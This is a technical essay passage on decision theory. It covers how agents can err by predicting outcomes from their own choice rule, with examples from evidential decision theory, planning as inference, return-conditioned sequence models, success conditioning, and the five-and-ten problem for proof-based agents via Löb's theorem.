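Drescher has a simpler example, in which there is no hidden state to be wrong about. The agent has a list of acts, A1, A2 and so on, and the value of each act is its number. It evaluates A7 at 7 and turns to A6. It knows that it maximizes utility and that an act worth 7 is available, so it infers that if it chooses A6, A6 must be worth at least 7. But A6 is worth 6. (Agents that reason by proof have a more extreme version of this problem, since an agent that can prove it won't take an act can prove anything at all about what follows if it does.)

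Yudkowsky points out that the inference would be correct in other circumstances. Suppose the agent chose, then lost its memory of choosing, and a trustworthy source told it that it had picked A6. It should conclude that it had calculated a higher expected utility for A6 than for A7. He compares this with the Kennedy assassination. If a reliable source tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you conclude that someone else did. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, then on the usual view of the case nobody would have. An agent that is choosing needs the second kind of conditional, and Yudkowsky gets it by cutting the choice off from whatever led to it.

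Wei Dai, who had proposed a related decision theory, replies in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the inference does no harm if prediction and valuation are separate steps. He even wants the prediction step to assume that A6 has the higher expected utility. He needs to predict what a very similar agent facing the same decision will do, and under that assumption the other agent would choose A6 too. After the prediction, the program discards the assumption and calculates the utility of the predicted outcome afresh.

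This works for the numbered acts. A6 is predicted to lead to the outcome worth 6, and a fresh calculation gives 6. It doesn't work for the road if the prediction step can draw every conclusion that follows from the assumption. An agent that assumes crossing was its best act concludes that the road was safe, and the predicted outcome then includes a safe road. When the program discards the assumption and values this outcome, it correctly values a safe crossing at 10. Doing the two steps in order is therefore not enough without a limit on what the agent can infer about the world from having chosen an act.

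Dai's program avoids this difficulty when it can run a complete description of the world with the act filled in, because changing the act doesn't change the traffic in that description. Yudkowsky objects that an agent inside the world cannot simulate all of it exactly, since the world includes the agent's own unfinished calculation.

### Acting for the sake of the past

Drescher thinks that some inferences from an agent's own act to the past are sound and that we should act on them. He therefore can't accept a simple rule that an agent may never make such inferences.

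His example in the talk is the strange fact that the state of the universe a billion years ago, together with the laws of physics, led to his right hand being raised now. If he wants this to have been true, he only needs to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but in his view he has exactly as much choice about the old fact as about his hand. In the book he calls such a link a subjunctive means-end relation. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* contrasts this with choosing an ice cream flavor only for its taste, which requires considering only ordinary causal links.

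Drescher uses the relation to argue for taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, where he thinks the agent's choice is linked in the same way to what the predictor foresaw.

The link between crossing and safety is less robust than the links in Drescher's hand-raising example and Newcomb's problem. The laws of physics connect Drescher's hand with the past whether he raises it on a whim, by accident or because of an argument. In Newcomb's problem, the link holds as long as the predictor's simulation covers whatever reasoning the agent uses. But crossing goes with safety only when the agent crosses because the road looks clear. If it crosses because of an argument about its own good judgment, crossing no longer goes with safety.

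A variant with two transparent boxes is harder to distinguish from the road-crossing case. The predictor simulates what the agent would do if it saw a million dollars in the large box, and fills that box only if the agent would leave the other box alone. The agent sees the million. Drescher argues that it should still take only the large box, because if it were to take both, the large box would be empty, even though it is actually full. An agent facing heavy traffic could try to reason in the same way that if it were to cross, the road would have been clear, even though it is actually full of cars.

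The two cases differ in how the facts came about. The predictor decided whether to fill the box by working out what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars, but nobody sent cars down the road, or kept them off it, based on what the agent would do on seeing them. The inference about the box therefore depends on a fact about the predictor, which an observer could check without knowing whether the agent chooses well.

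Drescher has no formal theory of when these inferences are sound, and he says in the talk that a fully convincing case would need one. He describes the book as sketching "what could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he says he meant the numbered acts to show only that an agent must specify what it holds fixed, and that different choices give different kinds of conditional. The Bayesian Investor blog's 2009 review of *Good and Real* agrees with his answer to Newcomb's problem but not with his reasons. The reviewer sees no reason to give the subjunctive relation more weight than a correlation unless it is really causal, and would rather say that taking one box *causes* the money to be there. The objection also applies to the road example, because crossing and safety are correlated too. Drescher needs a principle that counts the relation between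 taking one box and the money being there, but not the one between crossing and safety.

### Acting at random

Another remedy deals directly with the undefined probability. Programs that learn by trial and error commonly act at random some of the time, which is called exploration. Suppose the agent crosses with a small probability $\varepsilon$ when the road doesn't look clear, and never crosses such a road for any other reason. Then

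$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{cross, not clear})=\frac{\varepsilon\times0.015}{\varepsilon\times0.708}\approx0.02.$$

The answer is the same for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. A random crossing doesn't depend on the traffic, so the agent can't infer from it that there was a good reason to cross.

The size of $\varepsilon$ matters if the agent also expects to cross occasionally because it has noticed something reassuring. Suppose it expects to do this once in every 1,000 times that the road doesn't look clear. If it crosses at random once in a million times, nearly all of its crossings on such roads would be for a good reason. The probability is then defined, but it is about 0.98, so the agent crosses. If it crosses at random once in 10,000 times, the probability is about 0.89, which is just low enough for it to wait.

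Exploration also leads to losses. When the road doesn't look clear, the agent loses about 98 on average each time it crosses at random. If it crosses on 1% of these occasions, it loses about a third of what it gains by crossing clear roads. If it crosses on one in 10,000, it loses very little, but an agent that has to learn from experience would then wait a long time for its first example of such a crossing.

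A fixed rule could replace the random choice. A reply to Drescher, collected in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, considers an agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own program and "plays chicken", meaning that it takes any act it has assigned probability zero. When this agent imagines taking an act it doesn't expect to take, it can suppose that it took the act because it had assigned it probability zero, rather than by mistake or for a good reason. But the reply adds that the agent in the imagined world assigns that world probability zero, so the prediction is still based on a peculiar case.

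A more basic objection is that a random action may have different results from the same action taken deliberately. An agent that steps into the road at random may stop halfway, so the result shows little about what would happen if it crossed on purpose.

The world may also respond differently to deliberate and exploratory actions. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions a troll at a bridge who punishes exploration. Suppose he lets deliberate crossers pass and attacks anyone who crosses at random. A learning agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous crosses only when it explores, so the troll attacks it every time. An agent that starts out believing the bridge is safe nearly always crosses deliberately and gets across. Each agent's experience supports its initial belief, although both face the same troll. The post regards this as an unfair problem for learning agents. Still,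 the pessimistic agent has a well-defined probability for crossing, backed by ample evidence, but is wrong about what would happen if it decided to cross.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's experience can mislead it even if nobody punishes exploration. Suppose the predictor foresees what the agent will decide but not when it will act at random. An agent that usually takes only the opaque box gets a million dollars each time it does so. When it occasionally takes both boxes at random, the opaque box is still full, and it gets 1,001,000 dollars. In its record, taking both boxes earns 1,000 dollars more. But if it decides to take both because of this, the predictor will foresee the decision and leave the opaque box empty.

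### Conditioning on everything the agent knows

A defender of EDT can reply that the agent at the road went wrong only because it ignored some of its evidence. It knows that the road doesn't look clear. It also knows whether it has noticed anything reassuring, and if it hasn't, it has no business explaining a crossing by something it noticed. Let $E$ be everything that it knows. If crossing provides no further information about the road, then

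$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{cross},E)=P(\text{safe}\mid E),$$

and the probability is about 0.02 whatever the agent thinks of its own judgment. The armored robot, looking at the same road, gets the same number, so the two agents pass the swap test.

The reply also covers the agent that hasn't looked. The 0.98 came from crossings made after looking, and this agent knows that it hasn't looked. If it crosses now, it will do so because of an argument about its own record, which has nothing to do with the traffic, so the right probability is 0.3. Likewise, the professor knows that he has nothing he needs an excuse to miss.

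For the equation to hold, crossing must have positive probability given $E$. Otherwise, the left side is undefined again. Allowing for a small chance of a slip is enough to fix this. Since the agent knows that it hasn't noticed anything reassuring, it has no other explanation for crossing that could outweigh the slip.

The agent must also be aware of whatever connects its act with the road. Suppose that when the road doesn't look clear, it sometimes feels an urge to cross anyway, prompted by faint sounds that it doesn't consciously register. It has the urge in half of the safe cases and in one in a thousand of the unsafe ones, and until now it has crossed such roads only when it had the urge. Given that it crosses a road that doesn't look clear, the road is safe with probability

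$$\frac{0.015\times0.5}{0.015\times0.5+0.693\times0.001}\approx0.92.$$

This is above the 0.91 it needs. If it doesn't notice whether it has the urge, it will conclude every time that crossing is worthwhile, and only about 2% of its crossings on such roads will be safe. An agent that can notice the urge should count it as evidence before deciding, which is the idea behind the tickle defense of EDT. If it has the urge, the road is safe with probability 0.92 and crossing is a reasonable risk. If it doesn't, the probability is about 0.01, and supposing that it crosses anyway should not raise that figure.

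## Choosing a plan by assuming that it succeeds

The agent at the roadside judges the traffic correctly if it conditions on everything it knows. Some planning methods in computer science also condition on the agent's plan succeeding, which the agent doesn't know. This turns planning into a probability problem, where the method infers what the agent probably did given that things went well.

### Success as evidence

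Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the usual form of this idea, planning as inference. The designer gives each outcome $o$ a reward $r(o)$, a number that plays the part of utility. Levine then adds a true-or-false variable for success, whose probability rises with the reward:

$$P(\text{success}\mid o)=e^{r(o)}.$$

The planner supposes that this variable is true and works out how probable each act then is. If all acts were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

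$$P(a\mid\text{success})\;\propto\;\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,e^{r(o)}.$$

The exponential suits plans with several steps because it turns rewards, which add across steps, into factors that multiply as probabilities do. A probability can't exceed 1, so strictly the formula requires rewards of zero or less. If some rewards are positive, the designer can subtract the largest reward from every reward, which shrinks every act's total by the same factor, or treat $e^{r}$ as a weight rather than a probability.

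This method is attractive because it lets computer scientists plan with the good algorithms they already have for inference. It works well when every act has one certain outcome. Suppose three routes have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the best route gets a probability of 0.84, and a planner that always takes the most probable route will choose it. Levine shows that a planner that draws its route at random with these probabilities also maximizes a sensible quantity, which is expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

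### How the odds change

When outcomes depend on chance, the planner can fail to maximize expected reward. Suppose a safe act always gives a reward of 1, and a risky act gives 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The risky act has an expected reward of 0.6, so an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the safe act. But the planner compares $e^1\approx2.72$ for the safe act with $0.2e^3+0.8\approx4.82$ for the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

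Supposing success has changed more than the probabilities of the acts. It has also changed what the planner expects each act to lead to:

$$P(o\mid a,\text{success})=\frac{P(o\mid a)\,e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'}P(o'\mid a)\,e^{r(o')}}.$$

| Act and outcome | Reward | True probability | Probability × $e^r$ | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Risky, wins | 3 | 0.2 | 4.02 | 0.83 |
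| Risky, loses | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The chance of winning has gone from 0.2 to 0.83. If the agent disliked winning, with a reward of −3, the same calculation would put the chance at about 0.01. The evidence is the same in both cases, so these predictions fail the swap test. This couldn't happen with the three routes, because an outcome that is already certain stays certain whatever its reward.

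Conditioning on all the evidence, which corrected the agent's choice in the earlier road example, doesn't help here. Suppose the road doesn't look clear and is safe with probability 0.02, and the values are still 10 for crossing safely, −100 for being hit and 0 for waiting. Crossing gets a weight of about $0.02\times e^{10}\approx440$, and waiting gets 1. The possible collision adds almost nothing to the weight for crossing, because $e^{-100}$ is almost zero. The planner would step out unless the chance of a safe road were below about 1 in 22,000. Levine describes such a planner as one that assumes it has some control over chance events as well as over its own actions.

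The choice also depends on the unit of reward, which makes no difference in ordinary expected utility theory. If we multiply both acts' rewards by a number $\lambda$, the planner gambles when $\lambda$ is above about 0.45 and plays safe below that. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, use this number as an adjustable attitude to risk and score a plan by

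$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda r}\right].$$

The safe act scores 1 at both $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, while the risky act's score falls from 1.57 to 0.68. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the risky act's score approaches its true expected reward of 0.6. Shrinking the rewards therefore removes the distortion, but it also makes the two acts almost equally probable given success. At $\lambda=0.1$ the probabilities are 0.51 for the safe act and 0.49 for the risky one. The planner then has to take the more probable act, because drawing an act at random from these probabilities would select the risky one almost half the time.

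### Letting only the act vary

Levine's remedy is to let the planner adjust the probabilities of its acts while holding the probabilities of outcomes at their true values. It looks for the distribution closest to the one conditioned on success, among those that leave $P(o\mid a)$ alone. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of taking act $a$, the planner then maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,r(o)\;+\;H(\pi),$$

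where $H(\pi)$, the entropy of the choice, is the bonus for variety. The rewards now enter through an ordinary average, which is 1 for the safe act and 0.6 for the risky one. Without the bonus, the planner always plays safe. With it, the planner plays safe about 60% of the time, since $e^1$ and $e^{0.6}$ are in the ratio 60 to 40. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises this to 98%, whereas it would have made the original planner even keener to gamble. The predicted chance of winning stays at 0.2 throughout.

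In a longer plan, the same restriction applies at every step. The original planner evaluates an uncertain next step by averaging the exponentials of the possible future values and taking the logarithm of the result, so one very good possibility can outweigh many bad ones. The restricted planner averages the future values themselves.

Levine also fixes the probabilities of the initial state. In Newcomb's problem, the initial state includes the contents of the opaque box, so a planner that uses his method takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. An EDT agent could instead fix the probability of each outcome given each act, which would keep the chance of a full box at 0.99 if it takes one box. Rewards can't change the predictions in either case, so fixing the probabilities keeps valuation separate from prediction but doesn't settle whether CDT or EDT is right.

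*Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) makes a similar distinction in a model of human risk-taking. Its simulations compare agents that assume they control their own actions with agents that also assume they control the results. Assuming control over actions tended to produce more simulated joy and less fear, while also assuming control over results could lead to gambling. A planner needs to assume some control over its own later actions, because the value of a first step often depends on choosing the later steps well.

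Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, still list "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for planning as inference. They credit Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues with a correction that makes the planner maximize expected reward. In Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' 2024 paper, the correction does this only in the limit where $\lambda$ goes to zero. At $\lambda=1$ the corrected planner still takes the gamble, which they call a risk-seeking policy. They also show that the kinds of inference other researchers had used for planning suit only environments with little randomness.

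### Optimism or a taste for risk

A planner that takes the risky act need not have misjudged its chances. For any act,

$$\log\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,e^{r(o)}=\max_q\left[\sum_o q(o)\,r(o)-\sum_o q(o)\log\frac{q(o)}{P(o\mid a)}\right].$$

The right side describes an optimistic agent that can choose any forecast $q$ but incurs a penalty, the second sum, for departing from the true probabilities. For the risky act, the best forecast gives winning a probability of 0.83. The expected reward under that forecast is 2.50, and subtracting the penalty of 0.93 leaves 1.57.

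The left side is the logarithm of 4.82, which is also 1.57, and it contains only the true probability of 0.2. It describes an agent with accurate beliefs but unusual tastes, because it values an outcome at $e^r$ instead of $r$. It values the prize of 3 at 20.1, the sure payment of 1 at 2.7, and getting nothing at 1, so it is right to gamble. The two agents make the same choice from any set of acts, so, as with the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation, we can't tell from their preferences whether the oddity is in belief or in value.

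Economists have found related equivalences for people. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) models someone who weighs the benefits of a biased belief against its costs. For one class of costs, this person behaves exactly like someone who maximizes a criterion based on an act's better outcomes. This person also prefers skewed and riskier options. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2017) shows that preferences satisfying Savage's axioms also fit a continuum of other descriptions, in which the probabilities depend on what the act could pay.

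The equivalence no longer holds if the optimist ignores the penalty. Suppose the risky act wins with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2. Its weight is now 1.95, below the safe act's 2.72, so both the penalized optimist and the lover of risk play safe. But the forecast conditioned on success still gives winning a probability of 0.51. An agent that believed this forecast and maximized expected reward would value the risky act at 1.54 and gamble, so choices alone can distinguish it from an agent with a taste for $e^r$. *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) models roughly this sort of agent, as people whose beliefs respond to payoffs as if payoffs were evidence, and who then maximize expected utility on those beliefs.

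With the penalty in place, whether there is leakage depends on how the agent computes. A program can get 4.82 directly from the true probability of 0.2, without ever computing 0.83. Its dependence model passes the swap test, and if its designer meant $r$ to be the utility, the program's error is one of valuation. Another program might replace 0.2 with 0.83 in its model of the world and use that to score acts, which is leakage. The difference matters to anyone who uses the forecast. If a bystander can pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the gamble wins, they should refuse, because the true probability of winning is 0.2. But they would buy the ticket if they relied on the second program's forecast of 0.83.

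Another possible test uses lotteries with stated odds. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility, Second Version* adds these to the choices on offer to separate attitudes to uncertainty from the shape of the utility function. Someone who bets on long shots at the races but not at roulette, where everyone knows the odds, looks more like an optimist than a lover of risk. This test could misclassify a planner that conditions on success, because conditioning also inflates the planner's estimate of its chance of winning at roulette.

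### Sequence models asked for high returns

A similar mistake appeared in machine learning when researchers began training sequence models, the kind behind chatbots, to choose actions. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer of 2021, learns from records of past behavior to predict the next action from the situation and the return, meaning the total reward that followed. To get good behavior, the user specifies a high return.

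Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this fails with a choice of three acts that appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third never pays 1. When the user asks for a return of 1, the model copies the acts that returned 1 in the data, a third of which were the gamble. It gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data would not help. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a more extreme case, in which one act pays 100 with probability 0.01 and another always pays 10. A model asked for 100 takes the first act and averages about 1.

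Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, a model of this kind reliably achieves a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the world's responses to its actions unchanged. Their remedy sorts the records into groups that carry no information about luck, and labels each record with its group's average return. This raised the best average return on the gambling task from −0.02 to the maximum of 1, and also improved results at the puzzle game 2048 and at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random. Yang and colleagues instead let the model condition on a learned summary of the future, and train the summary to exclude whatever chance decided. Both methods apply Levine's restriction to data by letting the condition carry information about what the agent did, but not about how lucky it was.

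By 2026 the limits of the original method were familiar enough for *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) to list what it needs to find the best policy: a nearly deterministic world, data that cover expert behavior, and a unique best act for each return. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation.)

More recent work shows that conditioning on success can be safe even when outcomes depend heavily on luck, if one defines success carefully. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies a learner that keeps only its successful attempts and imitates the actions in them. Russo proves that if the learner does this exactly, its success rate never falls. To handle rewards of different sizes, he scales them to between 0 and 1 and treats each scaled reward as a probability of success.

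For the safe and risky acts, this means dividing the rewards by 3, so the safe act succeeds with probability 1/3 and the risky act with probability 0.2. If the learner started by taking each half the time, 62.5% of its successes came from the safe act, so it now chooses that act more often. Yet the prediction conditioned on success is worse than before, because losing never counts as a success and the risky act is therefore certain to have won, given success. The learner still improves because it never uses this prediction to score anything. It copies the acts in proportion to how often they succeeded, and these rates are proportional to the true expected rewards. In planning as inference with $e^r$, the rates are proportional to the expected value of $e^r$, which favors the risky act.

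The guarantee no longer holds if the learner counts only very high returns as successes. If success means a return above 2, only the risky act ever succeeds. In Russo's example, one of 100 acts reliably returns about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 and vary widely. A moderately high threshold helps the learner find the reliable act faster, but with too high a threshold, the learner favors the most volatile acts and performs worse.

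Even when it is safe, the method can be very slow. If two acts succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round moves the learner from an even split to 50.5% for the better act. Russo left open where repeated rounds would lead. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, they lead to the best policy that uses only acts the learner sometimes took at the start. The probability of an act it never tried stays at zero, however good the act is. With the safe and risky acts, ten rounds bring the safe act to 99.4%, but with Russo's two nearly equal acts, the better one takes about 230 rounds to reach 99%. These results assume that the learner knows the success rates exactly. Repetition also can't correct a bad definition of success. For example, ten rounds with weights of $e^r$ would bring the risky act to 99.7%.

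## The same error in agents that reason by proof

A planner that assumes success overrates risky acts, but an agent that decides by proving theorems about itself can underrate its best act, even when its premises are true and every step of its proof is valid. Like Drescher's agent with the numbered acts, it uses its own rule of choice to predict what an act leads to.

### Choosing by theorem

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an agent that chooses by proof. The world is a program that calculates a utility, and it runs the agent's program as part of the calculation. The agent can read the code of both programs. Let $A$ be the act that the agent's program outputs and $U$ the utility that the world's program outputs. The agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if $A=a$, then $U=u$", which decision theorists call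 moral arguments. It then takes the act for which it has proved the highest utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the world's program runs the agent's program once to fill the opaque box and again to see which boxes the agent takes. One can easily prove, without examining how the agent works, that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

The "if" in these statements is the material conditional of formal logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. "If 7 is even, then 7 is greater than a million" is true because 7 isn't even. So if the agent takes only one box, "if it takes both, it gets 1,000 dollars" and "if it takes both, it gets a billion dollars" are both true. The EDT agent that was certain not to cross the road had no probability for what would follow if it crossed. An agent that can prove it won't take an act has a different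 problem, because it can prove every conditional about what follows from that act.

Slepnev argues that this won't lure the agent into a bad act. If it could prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, it would take both and get 1,000, so its theory would have proved something false. That can't happen if the theory is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. But the argument doesn't cover conditionals that make an act look bad. These keep the agent from taking the act, so they stay true. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out this problem. (The pseudonym is Slepnev's, and UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's theory, on which the agent builds.)

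### Löb's theorem

Proofs are strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers. A theory of whole numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, can therefore express the statement "$S$ has a proof in this theory", written $\Box S$. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if such a theory proves "if $S$ is provable, then $S$", it also proves $S$:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box S\to S,\ \text{ then } \vdash S.$$

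Here $\vdash$ means "the theory proves".

By Löb's theorem, a theory that accepted "if $S$ is provable, then $S$" for every $S$ would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. This is surprising, because one might expect a good theory to accept all such statements. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in a similar way once they can express sentences that refer to themselves.

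The proof needs three facts about provability. If the theory proves $P$, it also proves $\Box P$. If $P\to Q$ and $P$ are both provable, so is $Q$. And if $P$ is provable, then it is provable that $P$ is provable. The theory can prove the last two facts itself. Now suppose it proves $\Box S\to S$, and construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $S$". If $L$ is provable, then so is $\Box L\to S$. $\Box L$ is then provable too, so $S$ is provable, and by the assumption $S$ is true. The theory has shown that if $L$ is provable, then $S$, which is equivalent to $L$. So it has proved $L$, and can therefore prove $\Box L$ and, from that, $S$.

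Löb's theorem can be useful to agents, because a proof that makes itself true can lead to a good result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing a game in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they do cooperate.

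### Taking five dollars instead of ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, presents the problem as two programs, which amount to this:

```
World:   if A = 10, then U = 10
         if A = 5, then U = 5

Agent:   search for proofs of
             "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
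             where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
         if a proof turns up with x greater than y, take 5
         otherwise, take 10
```

The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. Let $S$ be the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$". The following argument uses $S$ to show that this rule is less sensible than it looks.

1. Suppose $S$ is provable. The agent's search finds a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
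2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and "if $A=10$" is false. So $S$ is true.
3. These two steps use only the code of the two programs, which the theory can describe. It can therefore prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$".
4. By Löb's theorem, $S$ is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

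The second half of $S$ is a *spurious conditional*, since it holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten. This doesn't make the theory inconsistent. The theory can also prove that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10, and the two conditionals together imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, which is correct.

Without Löb's theorem, there would be two consistent accounts of this agent. Either $S$ has no proof, so the agent takes the ten and $S$ is false, or $S$ has a proof, so the agent takes the five and $S$ is true. The student who treated a pass as certain for her top-ranked act also had two stable options and no reason to favor either, but here Löb's theorem rules out the first account, so the agent takes the five.

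### Length and order of the search

The first step assumes that if $S$ has a proof, the agent finds it. A real program must stop searching at some point, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch published one in 2016. The agent must also search long enough to reach the proof. If it stops sooner, it finds no reason to take the five dollars and takes the ten, so it would do worse with a longer search.

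The order of the search doesn't matter for this agent. It may well prove first that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, but it then keeps looking for a proof that favors the five. *Embedded Agency* concedes that this is slightly unfair. A more even-handed agent would act on the first pair of conditionals it proved, whichever bill that pair favored. If it tried short proofs first, it would soon prove that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10, and it would take the ten.

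That might not help in a more complicated world. Suppose the world's program runs a long calculation before paying out the ten dollars. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation to the end, but a spurious one can skip it, because it only needs to show that the agent won't take the ten. The spurious proof can then be much shorter, as cousin_it points out, so an agent that starts with short proofs may find it first.

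But the Löb argument has a gap for the even-handed agent. The agent acts on $S$ only if it hasn't already proved some other pair, so "if $S$ is provable, then $S$" no longer follows from the code alone. cousin_it raised this objection when a reader tried to build an example. Another reader asked whether one could design a world in which a search that tries the shortest proofs first was sure to reach a particular spurious proof before any other, and cousin_it said he didn't know.

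His own worked example uses a biased search instead. A separate program gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks before acting on it. The program looks only for a proof that one particular act yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5, although the other act really yields 10. By Löb's theorem, it finds one. The agent checks the proof, finds no error and takes the worse act. Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev's agent also builds on, comments that the program differs from a normal proof supplier only in ignoring natural proofs. So an agent that checks every step can still choose the worse act if something else selects which proofs it sees.

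Slepnev's 2010 agent is harder to mislead, because it compares the highest utility it has proved for each action. If it proves both that the ten yields 0 and that the ten yields 10, it uses the 10. But if its limit on proof length excludes the proof that the ten yields 10 and allows the spurious proof that it yields 0, it can still take the five. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) objects that the designer can't determine from the world's program how high to set this limit. An agent with no limit would have to stop at some proof, and that proof might be spurious.

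### Where the ranking gets in

In the world's program, the payoff for taking the ten doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the proof that taking the ten yields 0 has to get the agent's wants from elsewhere. They enter at the first step, in the premise that the agent takes the five if it proves that $x$ is greater than $y$. This premise describes how the agent ranks outcomes, but the proof uses it to derive what an action leads to.

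A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post objected to including such a premise at all. Another reader had written out the agent's reasoning with its rule of choice as an axiom. For the five and the ten, the axioms would be that the agent takes one of the bills, that each pays its face value, and that the agent never takes an act if a true conditional gives some other act a higher utility. Then the agent doesn't take the five. But that makes "if it takes the five, it gets 20" vacuously true, and 20 is more than 10, so the agent doesn't take the ten either, which contradicts the first axiom. The commenter concluded that rules about which arguments lead to which acts don't belong in the theory used to produce the arguments.

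The agent in the five-and-ten problem avoids this contradiction because its rule refers to what it can prove rather than to what is true. But its designer can't simply delete the rule from the theory, because the rule is part of the agent's program, and "$A=5$" means that this program outputs 5.

To apply the swap test, let $M$ be the number of dollars the agent receives, so that we can change its utilities without changing how much money each action yields. The agent now looks for proofs about $M$, and takes the five if it proves that doing so leads to an amount it values more than the amount it would get by taking the ten. The first agent values 0, 5 and 10 dollars at 0, 5 and 10. The second differs only in valuing 0 dollars at 7, perhaps because it would rather get nothing than be seen taking the small bill.

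The first agent can prove that taking the ten yields nothing, by the argument already given. The second can't, if its theory is sound. To take the five, it would have to prove a pair of conditionals that favored the five. Since it would then receive 5 dollars, the pair would have to say that taking the five yields 5 dollars, which this agent values at 5, and that taking the ten yields an amount it values at less than 5. But it values getting nothing at 7 and getting 10 dollars at 10, so it never finds such a pair. It takes the ten and gets 10 dollars, which makes "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" false and therefore unprovable.

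The two agents face the same world and both prefer 10 dollars to 5. They differ only in how they value getting nothing, an outcome neither act leads to, yet they can prove different things about taking the 10 dollars, which fails the swap test. The error isn't wishful thinking, because the agent that predicts getting nothing is the one that dislikes it more.

The first agent's proof doesn't justify its choice, even if separation allows logic to settle the dependence model and the agent used only logic. The conditional it proved is true. But to choose between the bills, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the ten, and a material conditional doesn't provide this.

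Checking the agent's statements against the facts wouldn't expose the error either. Another comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world where one act yields 1,000 and another yields 5. A malicious adviser assigns 99% probability to each of two statements, that if the agent takes the first act it gets 1, and that if it takes the second it gets 5. The agent takes the second act and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent never takes the first act, so an adviser scored on accuracy would do very well. The argument that only evidence can correct a prediction depends on evidence eventually bearing on it. Here the agent never collects that evidence, because the prediction leads it to avoid the first act.

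### When a spurious conditional does no harm

An agent that knows it will take the ten may make absurd predictions about taking the five. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a person who thinks she would have to be blind to take the five. She still takes the ten, so she loses nothing.

A falsely high prediction about taking the five-dollar bill can also be harmless. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an algorithm that starts with the best outcome and looks for an act that provably leads to it. If it looks for a way to get $10 and tries the ten-dollar bill first, it finds a proof and takes the ten. From the agent's code, the theory can also prove that the agent won't take the five, and therefore that if it takes the five, it gets $10. This conditional is spurious, but the agent already has the best outcome.

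In general, if an agent takes an act because a conditional overrates it, the "if" part becomes true and the conditional turns out to be false. A sound theory can't prove such a conditional. If a conditional underrates an act and the agent therefore avoids it, the "if" part is false, so the conditional stays true. A sound theory thus protects the agent from acts that look better than they are, but not from overlooking good ones.

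This explains why comparing acts is risky. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, contrasts a maximizer with a satisficer, which looks only for an act that provably yields at least some threshold amount. If the threshold is 7, the satisficer can't prove that the five is good enough, because it would then take the five and get only 5. It can prove that the ten is good enough, so it takes the ten. It never relies on a conditional about an act it doesn't take. But a satisficer with a threshold of 4 might take the five. The note also considers an agent that keeps a default act unless it can prove that another is better, as in the five-and-ten problem. That agent is vulnerable because it has to predict what the default would yield even when it ends up doing something else.

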